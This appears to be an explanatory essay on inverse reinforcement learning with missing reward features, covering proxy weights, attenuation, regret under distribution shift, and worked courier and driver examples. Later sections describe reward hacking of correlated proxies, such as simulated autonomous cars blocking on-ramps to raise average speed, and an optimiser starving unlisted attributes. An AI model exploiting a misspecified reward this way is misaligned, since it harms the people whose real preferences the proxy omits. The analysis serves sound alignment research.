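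The shrinkage does matter when an engineer compares two fits. Cramer warns that coefficients from samples with different amounts of unexplained variation are not directly comparable. A driver with many concerns missing from the features will seem to care less about time than a driver with few, even if both value a minute equally. The shrinkage also matters when someone adds a hand-written term to the learned reward, such as a fixed penalty for collisions, because the penalty does not shrink with the weights.

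In practice, both effects usually occur at once. Cramer treats only the uncorrelated case and remarks that the correlated one would follow the lines of linear regression. Write the difference in the omitted feature as δ·Δf + r, where r is the part unrelated to f. The difference in reward is then (w + δu)·Δf + u·r, and the formula for attenuation gives

ŵ ≈ (w + δu) / √(1 + u²·var(r)/3.29)

This can make the sign rule fail. With w = 2, δu = +0.2 and a standard deviation of 2 for u·r, the sign rule predicts a learned weight above 2, but the formula gives 2.2 × 0.67 ≈ 1.5. When the omitted preference is strong, the sign of ŵ − w therefore doesn't reliably indicate the sign of δu. Ratios between weights are a better guide because the shrinkage mostly cancels out.

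### More demonstrations and Bayesian learners

In the moment condition, E_true[f] is an average over infinitely many demonstrations, but a real learner can average only the ones it has. Ziebart and colleagues point out that standard bounds limit the resulting error, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations typically halves this error. As in least squares, though, the estimate still converges to the wrong value. In the example of the short and long trips, the fitted weight per mile approaches −0.4, while the true weight is −1.

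A Bayesian learner reports a distribution over rewards, but that distribution can become concentrated on a wrong value. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir multiply a prior distribution over rewards by the softmax probability of each observed action. The log odds between two candidate rewards therefore grow in proportion to the number of observations. In the same example, suppose the learner starts with equal odds on −0.4 and −1 as the weight per mile. Each trip shifts the log odds towards −0.4 by 0.041 on average. After 100 trips the odds in favour of −0.4, the wrong value, are typically around 60 to 1, and after 400 trips they are above 10 million to 1.

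The narrowing is correct given the model's assumptions. It reflects how well the data single out the best weights for the listed features, and more data cannot move probability to a reward that the prior excludes. The multiplication also assumes that actions are independent given the reward. If 300 of the 400 trips are the same commute, they share the same difference in junctions, and the learner counts this one coincidence 300 times.

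Ramachandran and Amir's original version is less affected by a missing feature, because it gives every state its own reward instead of using a feature list. The learner can then represent a dislike of one difficult junction in that junction's reward. The problem returns if the state description lacks a relevant fact, such as whether a person is standing in the kitchen. Rewards for individual states also don't cover a city that the learner has no data from. To transfer the reward there, an engineer must describe the new states by their features, so a missing feature matters again.

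### Learners that match feature expectations

The algorithm of Abbeel and Ng has no softmax model, yet it loads the same features. Write μ_E for the demonstrator's average feature counts and μ⁰ for those of the arbitrary policy that the algorithm starts from. The first weight vector is the difference

w¹ = μ_E − μ⁰.

In the simpler of the two versions, the projection method, each later vector is again μ_E minus a point, which is now the closest the algorithm has come to μ_E so far. The max-margin version picks the direction that best separates μ_E from the counts of all the policies found so far. In both versions, the omitted feature can affect the weights only through μ_E, and it does so whenever getting more of g also means getting more or less of f.

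If the starting policy picks options at random and the demonstrator is a softmax chooser with mild preferences, the first vector is approximately

w¹ ≈ Cov(f)·(w + δu) = Cov(f)·w + u·Cov(f, g).

The learned direction is the w + δu of the maximum entropy fit multiplied by Cov(f). Each listed feature's proxy weight therefore depends on its simple covariance with g, whereas in the maximum entropy fit it depends on the feature's partial slope, so the two methods can give the same feature weights of opposite sign.

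The driver dislikes turns (−1) and tunnels (−3) and has four available routes, but tunnels are missing from the feature list. The maximum entropy weights are +2 for turns and −6 for highway miles. If the driver is a softmax chooser and the starting policy picks each route equally often, the first vector in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is about −1.24 for turns and −0.86 for highway miles, so she seems to dislike both. The best policy under these weights always takes route A, which has no turns or highway miles. In the second round the vector is +0.016 for turns and −0.023 for highway miles, so she now seems to like turning. By then the algorithm has nearly matched her feature counts, so the remaining difference is tiny and its direction is weak evidence of her preferences. Preferences inferred from these weights therefore depend on when the algorithm stopped.

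The algorithm can still produce good policies. In the third round it adds route C, and a mixture of mostly A with some C comes close to her average counts while avoiding every tunnel. Abbeel and Ng also suggest that the designer inspect the resulting policies and pick an acceptable one, and they show how to limit the number to inspect to at most one more than the number of features. This inspection is valuable when a feature is missing, because a person can reject a policy for a reason that is not on the feature list.

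Ziebart and colleagues describe a different failure in maximum margin planning, a related method that looks for weights under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. Such weights may not exist if the planner represents only part of what matters. For example, if the method can assign costs only to miles and turns, no weights will favour the route of a driver who goes further and makes more turns to avoid a tunnel. A softmax learner treats her detour as noise and shrinks the weights, but maximum margin planning has no noise model. On the withheld taxi trips, its predicted routes shared 75.3% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 78.8% for maximum entropy. Missing features could explain the gap, but so could imperfect driving.

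### Random dynamics

When actions have uncertain results, the demonstrator chooses her actions but not their outcomes. Gleave and Toyer show that the randomness (entropy) of a trajectory splits into a part from her choices and a part from the environment. A learner that maximises the total is biased towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Maximum causal entropy IRL maximises only the part from her choices. Under deterministic dynamics, the environment's part is zero and the two methods coincide.

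In the causal version, the moment condition still holds with discounted counts, and the derivative keeps its form but uses different covariances. The log-probability of an action in this model is its Q-value minus the value of the state, and a small increase in the weight on a feature raises the Q-value in proportion to the expected future count of that feature. Let F(s, a) and G(s, a) be the expected future counts of f and g after action a in state s. To replace Cov_true(f, g), take the covariance of F and G across the available actions in each state, average over the states the demonstrator visits, and sum over steps, discounting later ones. The same calculation with F alone, under the fitted policy, replaces Cov_fit(f).

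Covariance that random events create between features after an action does not affect the proxy weight. Suppose random traffic jams add both minutes and stress to a driver's trip. Minutes and stress will be strongly correlated in a log of trips. If jams are equally likely and equally bad on every road, they put no proxy weight on minutes, because the driver's choice of road doesn't change the delay or stress she can expect from them. If one road jams more often than another, her expected minutes and expected stress both depend on which she takes, and the weight on minutes will include some of her dislike of stress. When jams are random, regressing stress on minutes over complete trips gives the wrong δ, even if the regression includes the routes she turned down.

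The trajectory formula can also mislead an engineer when the environment is uncertain. Ziebart and colleagues multiply exp(w·f) by the probabilities of the transitions along the path, which they justify by assuming that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that the formula amounts to treating the demonstrator as myopic, meaning that she considers only immediate rewards. If she does plan ahead, the fitted weights can be wrong even when the feature list is complete, and an engineer could easily mistake that error for the effect of a missing feature.

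## Computing a proxy weight by hand: a courier who prefers quiet streets

A choice between two routes is simple enough to work through by hand, and it can show proxy weight and attenuation separately. Suppose a bicycle courier carries parcels between the same two offices many times a month, each time taking either a route through a park or a street route of the same length. She cares only about quiet, and she chooses as the softmax model describes. The engineer who fits her reward has no noise data, so the only feature is "park".

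Let f be 1 for the park route and 0 for the street route, and let g be 1 for whichever route is quieter that day and 0 for the other. Her true reward is 0·f + 2·g, so w = 0 and u = 2. With two options, only the difference d between their rewards matters, and the softmax model gives the first option a probability of

e^d / (1 + e^d).

The quieter route is always better by 2, so she takes it with probability 7.389/8.389 = 0.881, and the noisier one with probability 0.119.

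The park is usually the quieter route, but not on days when a school holds a sports day there. Write ρ for the share of choices in which the park is quieter. She then takes the park route in a share

p = 0.881ρ + 0.119(1 − ρ)

of her trips. The engineer's model gives the park the same probability, e^ŵ/(1 + e^ŵ), on every trip. Under the moment condition this probability has to equal p. Solving for the weight gives

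ŵ = ln(p / (1 − p)).

### The park weight for different noise patterns

If the park is always quieter (ρ = 1), she takes it 88.1% of the time and the learned weight is ln(0.881/0.119) = 2. The true weight on the park is zero, so the entire learned weight is proxy weight. The model still fits perfectly, because it gives every trip the same probability as her real preferences do.

If the park is quieter nine times in ten, she takes it in 0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119 = 80.5% of her trips, and the learned weight is ln(0.805/0.195) ≈ 1.42. If each route is quieter half the time, she splits her trips evenly and the learned weight is ln 1 = 0.

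| Share of choices in which the park is quieter (ρ) | Share of trips through the park (p) | Learned park weight (ŵ) | Least-squares formula (δu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 80.5% | 1.42 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 69.0% | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 19.5% | −1.42 | −1.6 |

The courier's preferences are the same in every row, but an engineer who refitted the weight in a district with noisier parks could get the opposite sign.

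At ρ = 0.9 the model still matches her overall share of park trips, but it is wrong about individual days. It gives the park 80.5% on quiet days, when the true figure is 88.1%, and 80.5% on sports days, when the true figure is 11.9%. An engineer reading the fit would see a courier who likes parks and goes against her own preference on about one trip in five. (The cost to her, once a navigation app acts on such a weight, is a matter for the next section.)

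Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a medical case with the same structure. Doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest, but the dataset lacks blood pressure. An analyst using ordinary IRL might conclude that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the decisions were poor. The data are equally consistent with every decision being good for a reason that went unrecorded. Benac and colleagues say that the choice between these readings depends on whether one trusts the record or the doctors more. In the softmax model, the weight on treatment B would be ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1.

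### Why the fitted weight is 1.42 and not 1.6

In the formula ŵ = w + δu, we calculate δ from the feature differences between the two routes. The park feature always differs by 1. The quiet feature differs by +1 in 90% of choices and by −1 in 10%, so δ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and δu = 1.6. The projection in EconIRL's documentation gives the same value if every choice counts equally.

The value 1.6 is the average of the reward differences, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2), whereas the softmax fit averages probabilities. If the park were better by 1.6 on every trip, she would take it 83.2% of the time rather than 80.5%. The 2.7-point gap arises because the softmax curve flattens at high probabilities. Compared with a constant difference of 1.6, the actual difference is 0.4 higher on nine days in ten, which raises the probability by only 4.9 points, and 3.6 lower on the tenth, which reduces it by 71.3 points.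 The net effect is 0.9 × 4.9 − 0.1 × 71.3 ≈ −2.7 points.

The gap grows as she cares more about quiet. At u = 0.5, the learned weight is 0.397 and the formula gives 0.4. At u = 4, the learned weight is 2.05 and the formula gives 3.2. The learned weight never exceeds ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, because even a courier who always took the quieter route would use the park only 90% of the time.

We can also try the attenuation formula from the previous section. The part of the quiet difference that "park" does not predict is 0.2 on most days and −1.8 on sports days, with a variance of 0.36, so the formula gives 1.6/√(1 + 4 × 0.36/3.29) ≈ 1.33. A version in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, which replaces the logistic curve with a very similar one based on the normal distribution, gives 1.31. Both shrink the weight too much because they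 assume the unpredicted part is normally distributed, but here it is lopsided and takes only two values. For a problem this small, the exact calculation is easier.

### More trips make the wrong weight more certain

In a real log, p is an estimate. With n independent trips, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.020 for 400 trips at ρ = 0.9. Multiplying this by the slope of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1/(p(1 − p)) ≈ 6.4, gives a standard error of about 0.13 in the weight.

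Trip counts give the same answer. Out of 400 trips, she takes the park about 322 times and the street about 78 times, and √(1/322 + 1/78) ≈ 0.13. MIT's course notes *The Delta-Method, Multinomial Distributions, and an Example* (2015) derive a rule of this form for the log of an odds ratio, which involves four counts instead of two. According to the notes, the approximation is doubtful if any count is below about 5. At ρ = 1, a record of 40 trips would be near that limit, with only about five along the street.

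With 10,000 trips the standard error falls to about 0.025, and the 95% interval for the park weight is 1.37 to 1.46, compared with 1.17 to 1.66 for 400 trips. The true weight is zero, which is 11 standard errors from the estimate with 400 trips and 56 with 10,000. *Inconsistent treatment estimates* uses the term "least false" for the values that a model's weights approach as data accumulate when the model omits something. Here the least false park weight is 1.42.

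The standard error also compares oddly with that of a correct model. Suppose the engineer obtains noise readings and fits both features to the 400 trips. The park weight now tends to zero, its true value, but its standard error is

1/√(400 × 0.105 × (1 − 0.8²)) ≈ 0.26,

where 0.105 is 0.881 × 0.119 and 0.8 is the correlation between the two differences. This is twice the standard error of the wrong model. Only the 40 or so trips on which the street was quieter can separate a taste for parks from a taste for quiet, and the correct model's error reflects how few there are. An engineer who preferred the model with the tighter interval would choose the wrong one.

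### Attenuation on its own

The example shows attenuation without proxy weight if the omitted feature is unrelated to the listed one. The courier now chooses between two routes, one a kilometre longer than the other. She dislikes distance, with a true weight of −1 per kilometre, and still likes quiet (u = 2). The feature list contains only length, and the longer route is quieter exactly half the time.

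When the longer route is quieter, its reward relative to the shorter one is −1 + 2 = +1, and she takes it 73.1% of the time. When it is noisier, the difference is −1 − 2 = −3, and she takes it 4.7% of the time. Averaged over all trips, she takes the longer route 38.9% of the time. Since the length difference is always 1, the learned weight is ln(0.389/0.611) ≈ −0.45. This understates her dislike of distance by more than half, even though δ = 0 and the least-squares formula predicts no change.

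Mood (2017), in *Logistic regression*, illustrates the cause with simulated data on who goes to university. Girls are more likely to go than boys at every level of IQ. The average of their two curves almost coincides with the single curve from a model that leaves out sex, so the predictions hardly differ. But the single curve has a smaller coefficient on IQ, because averaging two steep curves that are shifted sideways gives a shallower one. The courier also has two curves, one for days when the longer route is quieter and one for days when it is noisier. She would split her trips evenly between two routes of equal length, and making one a kilometre longer takes 11 percentage points off its share. If she cared only about length, the extra kilometre would take off 23 points.

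The quantity p(1 − p), which measures how much a small change in reward shifts a choice, gives a rough size for the effect. When two routes are equally long, street noise mostly determines the choice, and p(1 − p) is 0.105. A model that omits street noise predicts an even split, with p(1 − p) = 0.25, so 0.105/0.25 = 0.42 of the true weight produces the same shift. *Inconsistent treatment estimates* gives this factor for small weights, and it is close to the exact 0.45 for a weight of −1. The attenuation formula gives 0.67, which is far too little shrinkage. Among the distributions that Cramer simulated, shrinkage was greatest when the omitted variable took two values equally often, as quiet does here.

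### When the longer route is usually quieter

Now suppose the longer route is the quieter one nine times in ten. She takes it in 0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 4.7% = 66.3% of her trips, so the learned length weight is ln(0.663/0.337) ≈ +0.68, and she appears to enjoy distance although she dislikes it. The formula w + δu predicts −1 + 1.6 = +0.6, slightly less than the fitted weight. The fitted weight tends to be smaller in magnitude than the formula predicts (attenuation), but it can be larger when two-valued features are lopsided. The weight changes sign when the longer route is quieter in about 66% of choices. Between about 32% and 66%, she seems to dislike distance less than she really does, and below 32% she seems to dislike it more.

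*Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (Qian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contains a reversal of this kind in data from real cyclists. Qian and colleagues fitted a softmax model, with an adjustment for overlapping routes, to GPS traces of shared e-bikes. The alternatives for each trip were the routes other riders had taken between the same places, plus the shortest path. With only length, turns and slopes as features, the weight on length was +0.64, nearly five standard errors above zero. Adding 15 features for road type, bike lanes, crossings and the like changed it to −0.46.

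The weights and route data suggest why. The riders strongly avoided crossings, which made up 6.2% of the length of the shortest paths but 4.8% of the length of the routes people rode. Slightly longer routes thus tended to have a smaller share of crossings, so the weight on length partly reflected the riders' dislike of crossings. The true weight may not be −0.46 either, since riders may care about unmeasured features, but adding seven more features from street photographs, such as trees and visible sky, moved it only to −0.48.

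Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, caution that a flexible reward can absorb more than a missing preference. A driver who avoids a toll road may be saving money, but she may also have a deadline or lack a vehicle allowed on it, or the GPS may have missed part of the trip.

### Repeating the calculation with other numbers

The same steps work for any choice between two options with one listed feature:

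1. List the kinds of situation that occur and the share of choices that each makes up.
2. For each kind, compute the true reward difference d = w·Δf + u·Δg, using a guess for u, and convert it to a probability with e^d/(1 + e^d).
3. Average the probabilities using the shares. The result is p.
4. If Δf is the same in every kind of situation, the learned weight is ln(p/(1 − p))/Δf.
5. If Δf varies, multiply each true probability by its Δf and its share and add up the results. Then try values of ŵ until the fitted probabilities, e^(ŵΔf)/(1 + e^(ŵΔf)), give the same total.

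Now suppose the longer route is one kilometre longer on half the trips and two on the other half, and is quieter half the time in each case. She takes the one-kilometre detour 38.9% of the time, as before. For the two-kilometre detour, d is 0 or −4, so she takes it (50% + 1.8%)/2 = 25.9% of the time. The average extra distance to match is 0.5 × 1 × 0.389 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.259 ≈ 0.454 km per trip. A weight of −0.50 gives 0.458 and −0.51 gives 0.453, so the learned weight is about −0.51.

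The calculation can also run backwards. In the park example, suppose the engineer gets a noise map showing that the park is quieter 90% of the time, and suspects that the courier cares about nothing but quiet. If she takes the quieter route in a share q of her trips, then p = ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − q), and so

q = (p − 1 + ρ)/(2ρ − 1) = (0.805 − 0.1)/0.8 ≈ 0.881,

which corresponds to u = ln(0.881/0.119) = 2. If the log had shown her in the park on 95% of her trips, q would have come out at 106%, and quiet alone could not have explained her choices.

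## Predicting where the learned reward will work and where it will fail

Suppose the engineer builds the courier's learned reward into a navigation app, which sends her each day along the route that scores higher. "Park" is the only feature and its weight is positive, so the app always picks the park route. How well this works for her depends on how often the park is the quieter route where she uses the app.

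### Why the learned reward works on the demonstrations

The omitted feature splits into a part that the listed features predict and a remainder e:

g = δ·f + e

Substituting this into the true reward gives

w·f + u·g = (w + δu)·f + u·e.

With least squares, the learned weight is w + δu, so the true reward equals the learned reward plus u·e. A softmax fit also shrinks the weights, which adds error but mostly preserves the ranking of options. Because δ is a regression slope, differences in e are uncorrelated with differences in f across the options used in the fit. On those options, the proxy weight accounts for the part of g that varies with f, and the remaining errors tend to cancel.

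When the park is quieter nine days in ten (δ = 0.8), its learned advantage of 1.6 is 0.4 too low on ordinary days and 3.6 too high on sports days. These errors average to zero, but only the sports-day error reverses the ranking of the two routes.

The remainder also limits what a bad choice can cost. Suppose a planner picks option a, which has the highest learned reward, although option b is truly the best. Since the learned reward of a is at least as high as that of b, the true reward lost is at most

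u·(e(b) − e(a)).

If e is the same for every option, the planner loses nothing, even if the learned weight is entirely proxy weight. So the size of the proxy weight matters less for planning than how much e varies among the available options.

### The courier's regret

Regret is the difference in true reward between the best available option and the one chosen. The app's regret is 0 when the park is quieter and 2 otherwise, so it averages 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is again the share of choices in which the park is quieter. The table compares this with three other ways of choosing: drawing the route at random with the fitted probabilities (80.5% park), leaving the choice to the courier, and tossing a coin. In every row, the fit comes from a district with ρ = 0.9, and only the place where it is used changes.

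| ρ where the app is used | Always the park | Fitted probabilities | Courier herself | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.37 | 0.24 | 1.0 |

In the original district the app does slightly better than the courier, because she takes the noisier route on 11.9% of her trips and the app takes it only on sports days. The app keeps this lead as long as ρ is above 0.88. This assumes that her noisy trips are mistakes. If she takes the noisy street because she likes a bakery there, the app may not actually be doing better. Below ρ = 0.5 the app does worse than choosing a route by coin toss.

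In the first two columns of regrets, optimising the proxy by always taking the better-scoring route gives lower regret than sampling from the fitted model when the correlation holds, but higher regret when the correlation has reversed.

An engineer can predict the reversal by guessing u and the slope in the new place, δ′. Demonstrations from there would have given a weight of about w + δ′u, so the learned reward is off by u(δ′ − δ) per unit of f. At ρ = 0.2 the slope is −0.6, so the error is 2 × (−1.4) = −2.8. The app gives the park an advantage of 1.6 when on average it has a disadvantage of 1.2.

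### New places, people and options

A change of layout is the simplest way to break a correlation. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, where the coin the player must pick up is always on the right in the training levels. Agents trained on these levels can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. The two features are perfectly correlated in training, so e is zero there. In a level with the coin on the left, e is as large as the whole reward for the coin.

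A change of population works the same way. In the medical example of Benac and colleagues, where the record lacks blood pressure, a learned reward that favours treatment B picks the wrong treatment for the quarter of patients whose pressure is low. In a clinic where three-quarters of patients have low pressure, the error rate would rise to three-quarters. The reward may also be used for someone with different preferences. If the app also serves a colleague who prefers busy streets (u = −2), its regret for him at ρ = 0.9 is 1.8, because the proxy weight reflects the first courier's preferences.

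Part of the correlation disappears when a machine takes over the choice, even in the same district. When the courier chose the park, it was the quieter route 98.5% of the time, because she tended to avoid it otherwise. When the app always sends her there, it is quieter 90% of the time. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general problem. If an unrecorded factor influences both the action and the reward, its values are distributed differently in the cases where someone chose the action than in all cases. The average reward in those cases is therefore not what the action would bring if a machine imposed it. An engineer who judged the app from the courier's log of park trips would overestimate how well it would do.

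A learned reward that fits every old option exactly can still be wrong about new ones. With tunnels missing from the feature list, the learned weights of +2 per turn and −6 per highway mile reproduced the driver's rewards on all four of her routes, so e was zero. Suppose the city opens a fifth route with three turns, no highway and no tunnel. Its true reward is −3 because she dislikes turns, while the best old route has a true reward of 0. But its learned reward is +6, the highest of the five, so a planner would choose it every time.

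A change in the dynamics (what each action leads to) can have the same effect without adding any option. According to EconIRL's documentation, weights that are accurate for frequently observed comparisons can be fragile when a new policy or new dynamics rely on states and actions that the weights fit poorly. Comparisons involving those states and actions had little influence on the weights because they were rare in the demonstrations, but they may no longer be rare after the change.

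### Optimising harder than the demonstrator did

A planner can also break the correlation between the proxy and the missing feature, even when the world stays the same. Suppose the courier's feature were kilometres of park path, with a learned weight of +1.4, and route length had a weight of −1 per kilometre. If the engineer fitted these weights only to direct routes, the data contained no laps of the park. A planner free to choose any path would keep her cycling round the park, because each extra kilometre of laps adds 0.4 to the learned reward. The feature would then take extreme values that it never took on the routes where she found quiet.

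In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a correlated proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy did. In one test, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers in a traffic simulator. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. Optimising the proxy led the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway flowed freely while the cars behind the autonomous ones stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,280 to −57,380, whereas training on the true reward raised it to −930.

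Another of their simulators is closer to the missing-feature case. A policy sets lockdown rules in a pandemic, and the proxy reward omits the political cost of some decisions. Optimising the proxy lowered the true reward from −12.3 to −29.6. The true reward fell below that of the base policy in all five environments they tried.

The damage seems to come mostly from leaving familiar territory. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised the policy for visiting states and actions that were rare under the base policy, the same proxies produced more true reward than the base policy in every environment, at least with the best-performing strength of penalty. They also prove a bound. Measuring all gains relative to the base policy,

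(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r)·[(gain in proxy)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

where r is the correlation, σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions has moved from the old one. To compute χ², divide the new frequency of each state and action by its old frequency, subtract 1, and average over what the new policy visits.

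If the courier's own trips are the base policy, r is 0.65. In the original district, χ² is 0.86, so by the bound the app loses at most 0.21 per trip relative to her. It actually gains 0.04. In the district with ρ = 0.2, noisy park trips make up 80% of the app's choices, compared with 1.2% of the courier's demonstrated trips. That raises χ² to about 53, which is too large for the bound to rule out a loss of any size.

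Comparing only action probabilities can miss a shift in the states a policy reaches. In a diabetes simulator, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the base policy stayed close to it in each decision. But the small differences accumulated, and the simulated patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. For a task with many steps, an engineer should therefore compare both the planner's states and its actions with those in the demonstrations.

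Hard optimisation can also make a helpful correlation harmful by using up spare resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes and a robot whose objective includes only some of them, in a world with limited resources. In the paper's example, the designer of a content feed cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. If no amount can fall below zero, the best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. An optimiser that counts only revenue and engagement raises those two to 7.1 each and leaves nothing for the others, for a total of 14.1. As it does so, the person's utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. While there are spare resources, a change can improve the listed and unlisted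 attributes together, but once they are used up, increasing one attribute means reducing another.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* proves that optimising any proxy with a missing attribute eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. But a proxy made of the attributes that the person currently values most, relative to the resources they use, raises her utility near the starting point if the robot wastes nothing. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar pattern from experiments in a wide range of environments, where optimising an imperfect proxy often helps up to a critical point and does harm beyond it.

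Theorists disagree about how widely such models apply. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Sven Neth's objection that the model covers only proxies that leave attributes out, whereas a proxy might depend on every attribute and still be too simple. That restriction fits a reward with a missing feature. The paper also shows that if people consider no state of a finite world perfect, a proxy that misjudges a single state can be enough for unlimited optimisation to end in the worst one. In its example of a railway junction, a machine values three of the four switch settings as people do but ranks the fourth, which causes a crash, highest. The result establishes that such a proxy exists but gives little indication of how likely one is. When a feature is missing, the error is always u·e, so an engineer who can guess the feature also knows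 where to look for the bad states.

### When a proxy stays sound

Some proxies still work in a new setting because a stable cause links them to the omitted feature. Suppose a person guiding a robot arm cares about spilt coffee, and the features include the tilt of the cup but not the amount spilt. The weight on tilt is entirely proxy weight, since she doesn't object to tilting itself. But tilting a full cup spills coffee in any kitchen, so a robot that keeps the cup level will still do what she wants. The weight on distance from the laptop, in the earlier example, has no such stable cause behind it. The laptop was near her because she happened to be using it, and moving it away changes the distance from the laptop without changing the distance from her.

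Tilt is also an imperfect proxy for spilling. A half-empty cup can tilt further without spilling, and a robot that moves much faster than the demonstrator did can spill coffee from a level cup. The proxy is reliable only while tilt remains linked to the outcome the demonstrator cares about and the robot has no other way of affecting that outcome.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, make this last condition precise. They define an imitation surrogate as a set of recorded variables through which all of the action's influence on the reward passes. A learner that reproduces the demonstrator's distribution of the surrogate also reproduces her distribution of rewards, although it never observes the reward. If the arm can spill coffee only by tilting the cup, tilt is such a surrogate. The guarantee applies to the environment of the demonstrations.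 To apply it in another kitchen, an engineer must also assume that a given tilt spills as much coffee there.

Zhang and colleagues also work out when an unrecorded variable does harm. In their example, drones record the speeds and positions of cars on a highway, but not the tail light of the car in front. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the human driver uses the light to choose the right action every time and earns a reward of 1. A program that copies how often she takes each action at each recorded speed and position earns 0.5, because its choices are unrelated to the light. Copying would work if the light affected her action but not the reward. They prove that, when the engineer knows only which variables influence which, copying is guaranteed to succeed exactly when the recorded variables can block every link like the one the light creates between action and reward.

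IRL has this problem too. In an example from *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the driver can hear a horn that the drone does not record. She always responds correctly, so every recorded combination of traffic and action has an average reward of 1. The data therefore provide no basis for preferring one action to another, and the policy that IRL produces earns 0.5. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar example in which the learner also earns half the expert's reward.

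In these deliberately extreme cases, the recorded variables carry no information about the hidden one, so δ is zero and the remainder e is the entire omitted feature. The courier's app does better because "park" helps predict quiet.

Recording more variables to block a hidden link can make the learner do worse. In a second highway experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave one learner only the speed of the car in front, and the total difference between the distributions of its rewards and the expert's was 0.002. Another learner was also given the braking of a car on the left, and the difference was 0.29. The left-hand car's braking depends on the tail light, which influences the driver's action, and on the weather, which influences the reward. Using it therefore creates a link between action and weather that was not there before.

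Some influences hidden from the learner are also hidden from the demonstrator. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) treats these separately from variables that only the learner lacks. A gust of wind may affect both a car's recorded steering and the outcome, but if the driver could not perceive it, it does not reflect her preferences, and an engineer has no reason to look for its reward weight.

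### Why accurate predictions are weak evidence

A learned reward can predict the demonstrator's choices accurately and still fail when a new option appears. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the pitfalls of IRL, describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the same model predicts that she will carry on with the boring task. An assistant that optimised the learned reward might even find her more boring work. The model fails because its features include boring work but omit the goal, and the shortcut provides the goal without the work.

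A model that included the goal would always be right if every detail were correct. But slight mistakes, such as misjudging which tasks lead to the goal, could bring its accuracy below 99%, and choosing the most accurate model would then give the wrong reward.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is richer than this. The way a person studies, for example, may show that she is preparing for an exam, so the right model should predict finer details better. They call this reasonable but point to the history of language modelling, where programs that predicted each word from the few words before it outperformed programs built on grammatical trees, although linguistic theory favours the trees. A truer account of the mechanism need not predict better overall if it improves predictions only in rare cases.

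The courier's model has a milder form of this weakness. Always predicting the park is right on 80.5% of her trips, and a model that included noise would be right on only 88.1%, because the rest is randomness. The gap is under 8 points because it averages over ordinary days, when the two models make the same prediction, and sports days, when the model without noise is right only 11.9% of the time. The share of sports days in the demonstrations therefore limits how much the missing feature can reduce accuracy there, but the regret in a new district depends on how common sports days are in that district.

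Benac and colleagues found the same concentration of errors in simulated navigation tasks, where a hidden variable determined which way the expert turned at certain places. Ordinary IRL predicted only 59% to 68% of the actions at those places but nearly 100% elsewhere. In their cancer treatment simulator, a learner given only the month of treatment still predicted 87.9% of the decisions, compared with 93.7% for one missing just one tissue measurement.

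Closely matching feature counts doesn't guarantee a small loss of true reward either. Haug and colleagues bound the loss using a quantity they call the teaching risk. They scale the true weights, including those on missing features, to a total length of 1. The teaching risk is the length of the part that the learner's features cannot represent, so it runs from 0 to 1. If a learner matches the demonstrator's listed counts exactly, its loss of true reward is at most the teaching risk multiplied by the distance between the two policies' full feature counts, missing features included. In their row of five cells, the learner's only feature carries no reward, so the risk is 1 and the bound permits the mirror-image policy that earns −0.75 a step. A teacher can improve this worst case by demonstrating a policy that earns less. If she moves to the middle and then back and forth between it and the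 next cell on the right, she earns only 0.25 a step, but a learner with matching counts can do no worse than −0.25. The courier's teaching risk is also 1, because all of her reward depends on quiet, but her app's regret in the original district is only 0.2. When the listed counts match, a small teaching risk guarantees a small loss, but if the risk is large, the engineer still has to find out how the listed and missing features occur together where the machine will work.

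## Proxy weights observed in experiments with robots and preference data

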